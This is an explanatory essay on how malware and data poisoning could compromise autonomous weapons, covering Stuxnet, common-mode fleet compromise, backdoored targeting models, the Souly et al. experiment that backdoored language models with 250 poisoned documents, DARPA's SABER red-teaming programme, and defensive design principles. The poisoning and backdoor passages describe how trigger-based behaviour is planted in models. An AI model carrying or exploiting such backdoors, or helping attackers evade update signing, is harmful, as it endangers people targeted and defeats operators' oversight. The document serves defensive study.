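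Suppose malware in the example fleet becomes active only over one stretch of enemy coast, and the military tests the aircraft over a desert at home. Even ten thousand flights over that desert would not reveal the malware. More testing helps only if it covers new conditions, and it can't cover them all. Scharre quotes the office of the US Air Force's chief scientist, which concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states to test each one. Testing missed the flaw that shut down the F-22s' computers at the date line by chance, but an attacker can deliberately choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to hit.

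The rarer the trigger, the less likely testers are to find the malware, but the less likely it is ever to run. Tantawy notes that malware may wait years for the state it needs. The war may also be fought over a different coast from the one the trigger requires.

### Stuxnet, and how much of it applies to a weapon that moves

Stuxnet is the best-documented malware built to damage machinery while the operators saw normal readings. It targeted the Iranian uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges separated uranium gas. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, which analyzes both the code and the plant, found two separate attacks that most accounts treat as one.

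The earlier attack, which existed by 2007, raised the gas pressure. It infected industrial controllers that each managed valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges. The malware sat between the sensors and the legitimate program and passed every signal through unchanged until a very specific combination of conditions occurred. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room, while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in and couldn't get out.

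The attack that began in 2009 was cruder. About once a month it changed the speed of the centrifuges, for instance from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. It suspended the legitimate program, so the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that displayed them would have shown the last normal value, which would have looked right because the centrifuges normally spin at a constant speed. Many accounts wrongly claim that this attack replayed a recording.

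Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage this did. Langner says there is no information on how many controllers the malware infected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem in the winter of 2009–10 that directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant. But officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency say these centrifuges broke anyway, at rates of up to ten percent a year. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out early and baffle the engineers, and avoided destroying so many at once that the cause would be obvious.

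Langner argues that although the attack suited only one plant, its tactics would work against other targets. This is only partly true of a mobile weapon. An aircraft's position, fuel and camera picture change all the time, so 21 seconds of old footage would soon show the wrong landscape. The malware would have to fake the data for a whole flight and keep every instrument consistent with it. But other readings, such as "six munitions remaining" and "link healthy", should stay the same for hours, like the speed of a centrifuge, and malware could freeze them just as easily.

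Radars, other aircraft and soldiers on the ground may also detect an aircraft's true position, and the crew can count its munitions when it lands. Langner suggests that experienced staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. An operator several hundred kilometres from an aircraft can't hear it, and may have only the screen to rely on until somebody else calls.

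Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of a single plant, Natanz, and Iran's later changes to the layout would have made the pressure attack useless. Frequent software updates might likewise break malware written for a particular drone. But Natanz was unique, whereas an attacker who did as much work on one aircraft in the example fleet could reuse that work on the others.

### Malware for whoever captures the drone

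In spring 2025 several outlets reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its own drones to harm Russians who captured and reused them. According to the Finnish site Verkkouutiset, some versions burn out the USB port of a connected machine or prevent anyone from reprogramming the drone. Another stops anyone from copying the drone's memory, and another lets Ukraine intercept the reused drone's signal and find its new operator. By this account, the malware mainly affects the drone or the computer that controls it and doesn't spread through networks.

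All of this seems to come from one Russian-language video on Reddit. Forbes reported on the video, and other outlets then covered the Forbes story. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture* cites the Reddit post as the source, and iHLS says only that Russian soldiers "purportedly" filmed the video. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* attributes the claim to Russians who reprogram drones brought down by jamming, but its details match the video, so it is probably not a separate source.

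The claims of damage also grew as outlets repeated the story. Ptushkina (2025), in *Украинские беспилотники заражают российские системы вредоносным ПО*, repeated Forbes's description of fairly small damage to a drone or one computer. Xataka On's *Ukraine Is Sending Drones to Russia That When Captured Infect Military Systems* said that such threats now seemed to attack entire networks.

The claim is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it. The motive is real, because people do reuse captured drones. UNITED24 Media's *How Reverse Engineered Russian Drones Ended Up Flying for Ukraine* quotes the head of an aid association who called one usable Russian drone "a gift from heaven". Russia has reportedly set physical traps for the same reason. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* relays a Telegram channel's report of explosives wired to the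 satellite terminals on Russian drones. Ukraine would benefit from the malware story even if it were false, since a soldier who believes it will hesitate to plug in the next captured drone.

### How one flaw can affect a whole fleet

In a common-mode compromise, many systems are compromised at once because they share the same flaw, software or supplier. Engineers usually protect against failure with spares. If one aircraft's engine fails, the rest of the fleet can still fly, because engines seldom all fail on the same day. Spares don't help against a flaw in software that every aircraft carries. Three navigation computers on one aircraft don't help either if they all run the same infected program, since they will all give the same wrong position. A fleet with several different kinds of software would lose fewer aircraft to any one flaw.

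To compromise every aircraft at once through a shared flaw, an attacker also needs a route to all of them, such as the update server, and usually a common trigger, such as a date. Operators can ground a whole fleet on suspicion faster than malware could spread through it, as the Bundeswehr did with its Quantum Systems drones.

An enemy can also recruit a soldier by bribery, blackmail or persuasion. A traitor in one crew can do terrible harm, but the enemy must recruit the next crew separately, and each attempt risks exposure. Scharre adds that people behave differently from one another, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. They can also refuse an order that makes no sense. If a voice on the radio tells them to attack their own side, they may well suspect an enemy trick. A machine given the coordinates of its own base as a target will not reject them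 unless someone has programmed it to.

Scharre's contrast is real but perhaps a little too sharp. Human crews are diverse only if they have different information. If malware in the ground stations shows fifty operators the same false picture, many of them may sensibly approve the same wrong strike. People protect a fleet from common-mode compromise best when they can check what their screens show.

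### Could hacked weapons turn on their own side in large numbers?

Scharre argues that autonomous weapons create a new risk of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of them attack friendly forces. Malware is only one of the possible causes he gives, along with enemy trickery, software errors and unexpected interactions with the environment. He reasons that an autonomous weapon selects targets without human approval, so if something corrupts that selection, the weapon can keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Identical weapons have the same flaw, so many could do this at the same time, and an enemy who knows this has a strong incentive to hack them. Scharre adds that the weapons could cause serious trouble without firing. If they stopped responding to commands, friendly forces would have to avoid them, as they would a minefield or a mad guard dog.

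The claim that malware could make an autonomous weapon attack the wrong target rests on argument, because none of the sources consulted here reports a case. The rifle demonstration comes closest, but the researchers shot at paper targets and a person pulled the trigger. Secrecy makes the lack of reported cases hard to interpret. Olejnik notes that the US Department of Defense disclosed in 2021 that it had found cybersecurity risks in a guided missile, a missile warning system and the B-2 bomber, among other systems, but kept the details classified. A single-use munition that struck the wrong target would also destroy much of the evidence.

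One objection is that controlling many weapons takes sustained access. Olejnik points out that even an attacker who can get past a weapon's separation from public networks will find it hard to keep access reliable enough to prepare and carry out an attack. Assante and Lee say that attackers usually need long development and then tests on similar equipment before they can have a dependable effect. Dormant code partly answers the objection, because it needs no connection once it is in place. But the attacker then can't correct it, and it has to be written before the battle in which it must distinguish friend from enemy.

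I think this objection is much stronger against precise control than against mass fratricide. An enemy needs good information on the day to make fifty drones strike fifty chosen command posts, but much less to make them hit the wrong things near friendly troops. The first few friendly casualties would probably limit the damage by alerting commanders, who could stop launching drones but could not stop those already in the air and out of contact.

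Attackers may also prefer to use their access to spy on a fleet or ground it. Assante and Lee say that in industry spying is often worth considerably more than destruction, and the point applies at least as well to war. Someone who can read the example fleet's flight plans knows where each strike is coming and can move the radar in time, night after night, whereas a spectacular attack would probably reveal the malware and end the access. If the aim is to remove the fleet from the war, grounding it achieves most of that and requires far less control. Spying and denial therefore seem more likely than mass fratricide, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

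Assante and Lee warn that an attacker with sustained access can start with either spying or sabotage and move to the other when military goals change, so they want owners to remove spies even when there is no immediate danger. A commander who finds malware copying flight plans can't assume that it was only meant for spying.

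## Does autonomy make a weapon easier to compromise?

An enemy could do much of this to a remotely piloted aircraft. The infected computers at Creech served such aircraft, and the American testers broke into many kinds of weapons. Malware may therefore threaten autonomous weapons only because they contain computers, as nearly all modern weapons do. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015), the philosopher Michał Klincewicz argues that autonomy itself makes weapons more vulnerable, at least in machines capable enough to replace soldiers.

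### Klincewicz's argument

Klincewicz is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's moral case for autonomous weapons. Human soldiers get exhausted, frightened or angry, and some then disobey orders or commit war crimes. Arkin proposed giving robots an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules for the mission, and allows it only if it meets every condition. A robot with this program would never act outside the chain of command. If it worked, armies might have a duty to replace soldiers with such robots.

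Klincewicz objects that Arkin's program would first have to solve two hard problems in AI. One is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter to a decision without examining all the others. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot has to fetch a battery from a room that contains a bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and destroys both the robot and the battery. The bomb also goes off while a second robot, built to work out the consequences of its actions, is still deducing that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant facts, spends its time listing them.

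Something similar could happen over a town. In one of Arkin's examples, an enemy convoy has a hospital to its west, a block of flats to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The example aircraft might find its radar vehicle there instead of the convoy. A person sees at once that the hospital matters and the colour of the taxi doesn't, and may think of the time of day, because the street fills up when people come home. A program that reasons from rules can't tell at once which facts to leave out. The radar will have driven off before the program can work through every possible consequence of a strike, but if it cuts the search short, it may miss a fact that matters.

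The representation problem is the difficulty of turning sensor readings into something a program can reason about. Arkin's rules concern hospitals and enemy fighters, but a camera supplies only pixels. The program can't apply a rule about civilians until it can identify them, which is hard when a man may be carrying either a rifle or a crutch, and a fighter may have dressed as a civilian to mislead the aircraft.

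Klincewicz then argues that any solution will need enormously complex software. He expects a large collection of search programs for different situations, such as a hostage-taking or a fight in dense forest, rather than a single algorithm. Complex programs tend to contain more bugs, and attackers can exploit some of them. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program sets aside too little memory for incoming data, the excess overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can get the computer to run that data as instructions. So the complexity needed to make the weapon behave ethically also makes it easier to hijack. Klincewicz concludes that hijacked weapons would do far more harm than disobedient soldiers, and that this undermines the moral case for deploying autonomous weapons.

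Klincewicz finds the same conflict in the 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, which requires weapons to be robust enough to minimise unintended engagements and also protected against tampering. He thinks the software needed for robustness makes that protection hard, if not impossible, to achieve.

### Does a capable weapon need complex code?

Many autonomous weapons don't need to solve either problem. The Harpy's operators, for instance, deal with relevance in advance by choosing where and when to launch it. Klincewicz's argument is about machines that could take a soldier's place in a town, and it hardly applies to a radar-hunting missile or a resupply boat.

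A military might also field a weapon that needs this kind of judgement and lacks it. US Army Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026) that systems able to decide when to fire without a human in the loop already exist, but he would not say whether anyone had used them in real operations. By Klincewicz's reasoning, such a weapon might have simpler software and so be harder to hack, but the moral case for it would still fail because it would be rash.

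Klincewicz's claim that capable weapons need complex code is less true of weapons that use machine learning. He says in a note that he left machine learning out of his argument, and most of his discussion concerns programs that apply rules to symbols. The code of the target-recognition model in the example aircraft instead repeats a few arithmetic operations on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted. A better model may have ten times as many weights and hardly any more code. Extra weights don't cause buffer overflows, so greater capability no longer has to mean many more bugs of the kind Klincewicz describes.

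This helps the defender less than it might seem to, because a model still needs camera drivers, software libraries and programs that prepare its training data, all of which can have ordinary bugs. The complexity has also moved into the model's weights, where a programmer can't read it, and attackers have found ways to exploit that.

Even in ordinary software, the number of bugs is a poor measure of danger. A bug helps an attacker only if hostile input can reach it and the faulty part can affect something important. A flaw in the image-processing computer is less serious if that computer can't release a munition, and verified isolation is meant to guarantee that separation. Klincewicz replies that every computer system can be broken into, but an enemy in a war doesn't have the unlimited time and money that this may require.

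Klincewicz's comparison of harms is the weakest part of his argument. He admits in a note that he takes it for granted and that it needs a more rigorous defence. Suppose that replacing human crews with the example fleet prevents 20 unlawful deaths a year. Suppose also that a hijacking would seize 100 of the aircraft while they were armed and in the air, and that each of their 600 munitions would kill one person. The expected harms are equal if the chance of a hijacking is 20 in 600, or about 3.3 percent a year. If the chance is higher, human crews are safer.

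Nobody knows whether a real fleet would be above or below such a threshold. Klincewicz writes that if militaries ever deploy these weapons, enemies will hack and hijack them, which would put the chance close to 100%. But his evidence is mostly about intrusions into military networks and intercepted drone video. Those cases are evidence that somebody will get in, but they are much weaker evidence that the intruder could take control of the weapons.

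### Remotely piloted weapons have the weakness too

Klincewicz's cases include the Predator video feeds that militants recorded in Iraq and the loss of the RQ-170 to Iran, which he thinks may have involved hacking. Neither aircraft was an autonomous weapon of the kind he opposes. If militaries can't secure these simpler machines, pessimism about more complex ones is justified, but keeping a human pilot evidently doesn't solve the problem.

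A remotely piloted aircraft also depends on its radio link for the whole flight, while an autonomous one can switch its receiver off. Klincewicz considers sealing the weapon off from all communication. He grants that an enemy would then find it difficult or impossible to hijack, even if its software were full of bugs. But he thinks it would be useful only in predictable places, such as open desert or water, and that nobody would clearly be responsible if it killed innocent people. He adds in a note that it might still need satellite navigation, which would leave one outside signal coming in. Sealing the aircraft in flight also doesn't stop malware that arrived in an earlier update, and it prevents the owner from calling the aircraft back.

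Autonomy gives an attacker one clear advantage, which is that the weapon already contains software to fly and to find targets. Malware that takes a remotely piloted aircraft away from its pilot must do both itself, or the attacker must do them by radio. An attacker who can change an autonomous weapon's list of permitted targets can leave the rest of its software as it is, in every aircraft the malware has reached. Autonomy may therefore have more effect on what an attacker can do after a successful attack than on how easily the attack succeeds.

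### Insecure computers underneath

*The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a white paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, raises a similar worry without relying on the frame problem. Military AI has to run on computers, and nearly all computers can be hacked. Eckersley judged that attackers had a significant advantage over defenders, and that AI weapons would run on insecure platforms until this changed.

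Eckersley thought the danger was especially serious when people are far from the weapon or have little input, for example when they only approve targets that an algorithm selects. They may take longer to notice that an enemy has control, and they may be unable to reach an off-switch or reinstall the software. Shared code also means that one attack could compromise a whole fleet. He therefore wanted militaries to keep machine learning out of target selection and fire control in the near future, and to use it for work such as logistics, equipment repair and defensive cybersecurity.

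His premise about attackers was a judgement about 2018, and it is hard to say whether it still holds. Tools that find flaws automatically can help either side. An owner who uses them first can repair a flaw before the enemy exploits it, but only if the repair reaches the weapon in time. Eckersley pointed out that embedded computers, the kind built into cars and machinery, rarely receive automatic security updates and get little human attention. Military aircraft may be slower still to receive a repair, since their owners will want to test it and can't install it during a mission. Defenders could therefore gain the advantage on phones and servers while weapons remained easy to attack.

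In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an exercise about a fictional future crisis, in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The exercise is not evidence of who would win, but the Army's account, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (EIN Presswire), names legacy systems and uneven modernisation among the sources of vulnerability. Those weaknesses would also affect remotely piloted weapons. On Eckersley's account, autonomy mainly adds a delay before a person notices a problem and difficulty in intervening.

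### How a model can learn to misbehave

Machine learning adds a weakness that ordinary programs do not have. In training, a computer runs the model on many labelled examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the model's answers closer to the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and an attacker can change it by changing the examples.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data, which can produce a backdoored model. Suppose an attacker adds pictures to the example fleet's training data that show radar vehicles with a yellow diamond on the roof, and labels them "civilian lorry". The model still learns to recognise radar vehicles, but it also learns to classify vehicles with a yellow diamond as civilian. It gives correct answers for pictures without the diamond, so it passes its tests unless they happen to include a picture with one. When the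 war starts, the enemy paints yellow diamonds on its radar vehicles so that the model classifies them as civilian.

An attacker who can reach the finished model can alter its weights without touching the original training data, for instance by training a copy a little further on poisoned examples and swapping the files. Another attacker might not need access to any of the owner's computers. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation of a DARPA research programme, lists manipulating the physical environment as one way to poison training data. An enemy who knew that engineers improve the model with mission footage could put yellow diamonds on real civilian lorries for several months. The owner's staff would label every picture correctly, but the model might still learn to associate the diamond with civilian vehicles.

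A clean model and a backdoored one can run on identical code and differ only in their weights, so reading the code doesn't reveal the backdoor. The behaviour comes from many weights acting together, so no single weight means "ignore vehicles with diamonds". A digital signature lets the owner check whether anyone has changed the model since it was signed. This helps detect a swapped file, but a model poisoned during training, before it was signed, will still have a valid signature.

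The word malware fits here, even though weights are numbers and look more like data than like a program. The weights stay on board as a program does, and they govern how the aircraft responds to everything its camera sees, whereas a flight plan governs only one flight. The painted lorries are the most awkward case, because the owner's own engineers trained and installed the model. The word still applies because an enemy deliberately caused the harmful behaviour, which is now inside the aircraft.

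The owner has to retrain or replace a model that has a backdoor in its weights. A scanner that searches for hostile code won't find the backdoor, and restoring the model from a backup won't remove it if the backup has the same weights.

### An experiment with 250 poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a very large training set dilutes the poison in language models, which learn from text. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (essentially the weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

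The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The team wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and amount of poison, for a total of 72.

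The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The team measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and the rises exceeded 200.

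The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, so more clean data may help if it comes after the poisoned data.

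The experiment is good evidence about the language models it tested, but it involved no images or weapons. A targeting model learns from labelled images that a military or its contractor has collected, and these may be much harder to tamper with than the public web. Nobody can say how many images would be equivalent to 250 documents. The trigger was an exact piece of text, whereas a painted diamond has to work from different heights, through haze and perhaps on a thermal camera. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour may take more examples, and that they did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that commercial models receive. For a fielded targeting system, the result mainly casts doubt on the assumption that a large dataset is enough protection.

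Language models may affect targeting more directly in command centres. The Pentagon's Maven system helps commanders decide what to target. CBS News reported, citing military and industry sources, that people query Maven through Anthropic's Claude language model. In principle, a backdoor in such a model could distort what an officer reads before approving a strike, though CBS reported no sign of one.

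### DARPA's tests on vehicles and drones

Bastian manages a DARPA programme that studies whether attacks on learned models would work in battle. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that researchers had tested most such attacks in simulations or tightly controlled settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI were "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory researchers usually have complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. An enemy may not have that control or access.

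SABER is a 24-month programme to build a red team that attacks AI systems in realistic conditions. It sets aside nine months for a self-driving ground vehicle and nine for a drone with rotors, with four experiments on each. The red team tries to slow the vehicle down or make the drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. It can combine physical tricks such as decoys with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the organisers will vary how much the red team knows about the target to find out how much inside information matters. The team must consider several sensors at once, such as the ground vehicle's cameras and laser scanner.

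Bastian gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three θ values are weightings that add up to one. Suppose the red team cuts a vehicle's speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.5, and T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weightings, the average of the three is 0.4, so R is 1 divided by 0.4, or 2.5. The programme's goal is to raise R 20 percent above its starting value by the third experiment, which here means 3.0. The team could achieve that by slowing the vehicle to 6 kilometres an hour, or by producing the original attack in half the time.

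A better score may therefore mean only that the attack has become quicker or needs fewer resources. For the drone version, the presentation lists the mission failure rate as the figure to measure under attack. Taken literally, this would mean that more successful attacks lower the score, so the team will presumably use the success rate under attack instead.

SABER is also narrower than the question Klincewicz raised. It covers only attacks that involve the AI, so it excludes conventional cyberattacks with conventional effects, such as malware that simply takes over the flight controls. Its main measures are speed and mission failure, so a drone that struck the wrong target might count the same as one that never arrived. It still examines much more than the AI model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused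 on the model", although an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data links or the systems used for development.

DARPA has published the plan and scoring method, but no test results appear to be public. The contracts are recent. BAE Systems received one worth $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests.

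A red team may also need access to the firms that train the models, since a test on a finished drone can easily miss a rare trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund periodic attempts to compromise AI systems at leading companies, starting with one or two that volunteer. The teams would include specialists in both network intrusion and machine learning, because each group usually lacks the other's skills. They would attack replicas of the training systems so that a successful test wouldn't poison a real model.

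## What design principles have been proposed, and do militaries follow them?

A red team looks for weaknesses already in a system. Engineers also have principles for introducing fewer weaknesses and for limiting the harm from those they miss. Most of these principles come from ordinary computing and predate today's autonomous weapons. Each one obstructs a particular step in an attack, so it helps to follow one attack through all of them.

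Suppose an enemy wants to send the example fleet an update that makes the mission computer ignore abort commands, but so far has only a password stolen from an engineer at the manufacturer.

### From a stolen password to 1,000 aircraft

The attacker first needs somewhere to use the password. The update server may accept logins from engineers at home and through a remote support tool, a customer web page and an old, forgotten file-transfer service. Having fewer access points means switching off any that the work doesn't require, which leaves the manufacturer fewer routes to defend. Designers can do the same on the aircraft, for instance by disconnecting the maintenance port in flight. But the update route has to remain because the fleet needs updates.

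Many networks check users when they connect and then trust whatever they do inside. A "zero trust" network checks every request, verifying who is making it, from which device, and whether that person is allowed to have what they requested. An attacker with a stolen password might get onto the office network, but the update server would still reject an unfamiliar laptop. An attacker who has taken over an engineer's laptop while she is logged in may well get through.

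Zero trust also suits offices better than aircraft, because an office server can check a central directory to see whether a key is still valid. An aircraft out of contact has to rely on the list it took off with, so a key that the owner cancelled after takeoff still works on it.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions that the job requires. An engineer who works on the map display can change only the map display. The update server can send files but can't approve them, and the planning program can submit a flight plan but can't rewrite the flight control software. These limits block an attacker who controls one account or program from using it to gain control of another. In practice, permissions tend to expand because people who need wider access temporarily end up keeping it.

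If the attacker still reaches the update server and replaces the real file with a malicious one, a digital signature should expose the switch. The manufacturer runs the real file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number that changes if even one character changes. It then uses a secret key to turn that number into a signature. Every aircraft carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The aircraft works out the number for the file it received, finds that the signature doesn't match, and rejects the file.

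The signature fails if the attacker controls the supplier's signing process, because it proves only that a file went through that process, not what the file does. An attacker who gets into the machine that assembles the program can add malware before the program is signed. The manufacturer then signs the infected program, and all 1,000 aircraft accept it. The SolarWinds attackers did this to civilian customers in 2020. An attacker can get the same result by stealing the secret key or gaining the ability to submit files to the machine that holds it. A valid signature may even help the attacker, since people who see it have less reason to keep looking for malware.

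Manufacturers can make the signing process harder to compromise. They can keep the key on a device that never connects to a network and require two people to use it together. Two teams can build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results, which would expose tampering on one team's machine, but not a malicious line in the shared source code. The military can also add its own signature after testing the update, so that an attacker has to get past two organisations. These steps delay the update, and the fleet flies with the unrepaired flaws in the meantime.

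An attacker could also send the fleet a genuine, correctly signed version of the software from two years ago, then exploit a flaw that the manufacturer has since repaired. Designers can prevent this by making the aircraft refuse any version older than the one it has.

Malware on an aircraft usually has to survive a restart, and verified start-up makes this harder. When the power comes on, a small program that nobody can alter after manufacture checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until everything is running. The checks catch malware that has rewritten the stored software after arriving by a route such as the radio link. They don't catch malware with a valid signature, or malware that exists only in working memory and disappears at switch-off, possibly after it has done its damage. They also make sabotage easier, because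 corrupting one essential file is enough to ground the aircraft.

Monitoring compares what a system is doing with what it normally does, which reduces the time an attacker can spend inside unnoticed. An unscheduled update is one warning sign, and in one account of the Quantum Systems attack it was the key one. Malware that discards only the abort command is harder to spot, because the system behaves normally until somebody sends that command. A person can't respond to a warning while the aircraft is out of contact, but an onboard defence agent (software that acts against intruders by itself) might.

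Once the owner finds the malware, recovery to a known good state removes the attacker's foothold by replacing the infected software with a clean copy. If one crew needs two hours per aircraft and the example fleet has 20 crews, this takes 100 hours, or just over four days of nonstop work. The owner also has to know which copy is clean. If the malware arrived in March and somebody finds it in September, every backup since March contains it. Because of the rule against older versions, the aircraft will also reject the clean software from February until the manufacturer reissues it under a new version number.

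An aircraft may also detect in mid-flight that its software may be compromised. It could then lock its weapons, ignore new targets and fly home on a route stored before takeoff. This is meant to stop the attacker from completing the last step, the harmful act. Similarly, the US directive on autonomy in weapons says that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start selecting its own targets if communications are lost.

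No single response is safe in every situation. If friendly troops depend on the aircraft for protection, locking its weapons may get them killed, and an enemy could take the fleet out of the war just by triggering the response. The part of the system that chooses the response must also be one that the malware can't change. Designers may try to guarantee this with isolation and formal verification, a machine-checked proof that software meets its specification.

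### The Johns Hopkins list for military systems

Chuck Crossett works at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre whose work includes military systems. Crossett (2019), in *Resilience in the Face of Cyberattacks*, recommends ten principles for weapons and other military equipment:

1. Treat cyberattack as a threat to design against from the start, as one would treat a missile.
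2. Design out vulnerabilities by reducing complexity, and strip bought or open-source software of everything the mission doesn't need.
3. Raise the cost of getting in, including through maintenance equipment.
4. Raise the cost of moving around inside, with separate segments, monitored choke points and a mixture of hardware and software.
5. Know what is happening in the system at all times, and decide beforehand what operators should do about a warning.
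6. Reduce the effect of an attack that succeeds, with varied backups and, for the most important functions, methods that need no computer.
7. Plan how to get the system back to a trustworthy state quickly.
8. Assess and test constantly, and let red teams attack the system again and again.
9. Protect the system while building it, which includes its suppliers and its design documents.
10. Protect it in use, with updates, restarts, training and drills as a normal part of operations.

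The list mostly gives aims and leaves designers to choose the mechanisms. It doesn't mention signed updates or zero trust by name, although Crossett wants designers to verify all inputs, accesses and activity as far as the mission allows. He says that none of the ideas is original and presents them as current best practice. The list is therefore expert advice rather than the result of an experiment comparing weapons built in different ways.

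Crossett admits two of his recommendations conflict. A simple system is easier to check, but a system with several operating systems and suppliers forces an attacker to find several flaws. If every aircraft in the example fleet runs the same mission program, engineers have only one program to examine, but an attacker needs only one flaw to reach the whole fleet. If half the fleet runs a second program, written separately, an attacker who finds a flaw in one program should reach only 500 aircraft. But the engineers then have about twice as much code to examine and will probably miss more flaws. Crossett says no single balance suits all military systems.

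He also describes a weakness that comes from military discipline. Armed forces tightly control the design of their equipment, so each aircraft matches its manual. An enemy who gets the manual learns which protections the aircraft has and lacks, and how the crew will interpret a fault. Hackers rarely know an ordinary company this well before they break in.

### Keeping attackers out, and carrying on when they get in

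Crossett wants militaries to keep intruders out of their computer systems as well as they can, but also to assume that some will get in, because weapons stay in service for years or decades and face the most capable attackers in the world.

Snyder and Heitzenrater (2024) make the same distinction in *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems*, a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND. They use "defensive measures" for efforts to guard the boundary, such as security controls and monitoring, and "resiliency" for design that keeps the loss from an attack within acceptable limits while the system goes on working. In the example fleet, the signature check on updates is a defensive measure, and a second navigation system with different software is a resiliency measure. If malware gets past the check and disables an aircraft's main navigation system,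 the aircraft can still navigate with the second.

The second system has to be different from the first, because the same attack can compromise an identical spare. Suppose each navigation computer fails by chance on one flight in 1,000. Two computers that fail independently would then fail together on about one flight in a million. But if both run the same program, the chance of losing both to malware is roughly the chance that the attack succeeds, which might be one in 50.

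Snyder and Heitzenrater propose a design rule called cyber separability. Engineers first work out which functions the mission or people's safety depends on. Each of these functions must then have at least one backup that is different enough that a single cyberattack is unlikely to affect both. Their example is using different types of processor for critical controls. A backup takes up space and adds weight and heat, so a small aircraft might have to give up fuel or a munition to carry it.

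Security also differs from ordinary safety because a hijacked aircraft's engine, sensors and release mechanism may all work normally while an attacker controls them. A health check that looks only for broken parts would miss the hijacking.

Snyder and Heitzenrater describe an approach that may help, which safety engineers developed after disasters including the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Because complex systems can go wrong in too many ways to list, designers can instead define the smaller set of conditions in which a system should stay, and build controls that keep it there. One such control might lock the example aircraft's weapons whenever it is outside the search area. The designers wouldn't need to predict what malware might do. But the control won't work if the malware can move the boundary of the search area or feed the lock a false position.

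Advice about completing the mission is hard to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets. A cargo aircraft that still delivers ammunition with malware aboard has done well, but an armed aircraft that keeps searching for targets while an enemy controls part of it may do more harm than one that abandons its mission. Snyder and Heitzenrater recognise that the consequences can go beyond mission failure if an enemy takes control. For such a weapon, resilience should probably mean keeping the ability to navigate, communicate and return, but losing the authority to attack as soon as there is serious doubt about whether it has been compromised.

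### Weapons in the US Air Force

The Pentagon has adopted much of this thinking as policy. Snyder and Heitzenrater examined how far the US Air Force had put it into practice by March 2022, when they completed the work. They used policy documents, academic literature, commercial practice and their own assessments of Air Force efforts, but did not count how many programmes did well or badly.

They found that Pentagon policy called for engineers to design security into weapons, but that this had not become general practice in the Air Force. Programmes relied too heavily on the Risk Management Framework, a process for applying security controls to a system and assessing its risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology created the framework for commercial computer systems, whose buyers can't change the design. The Pentagon can change a weapon's design, but it had come to use the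 framework in much the same way, with engineers designing the system first and others trying to secure it afterwards.

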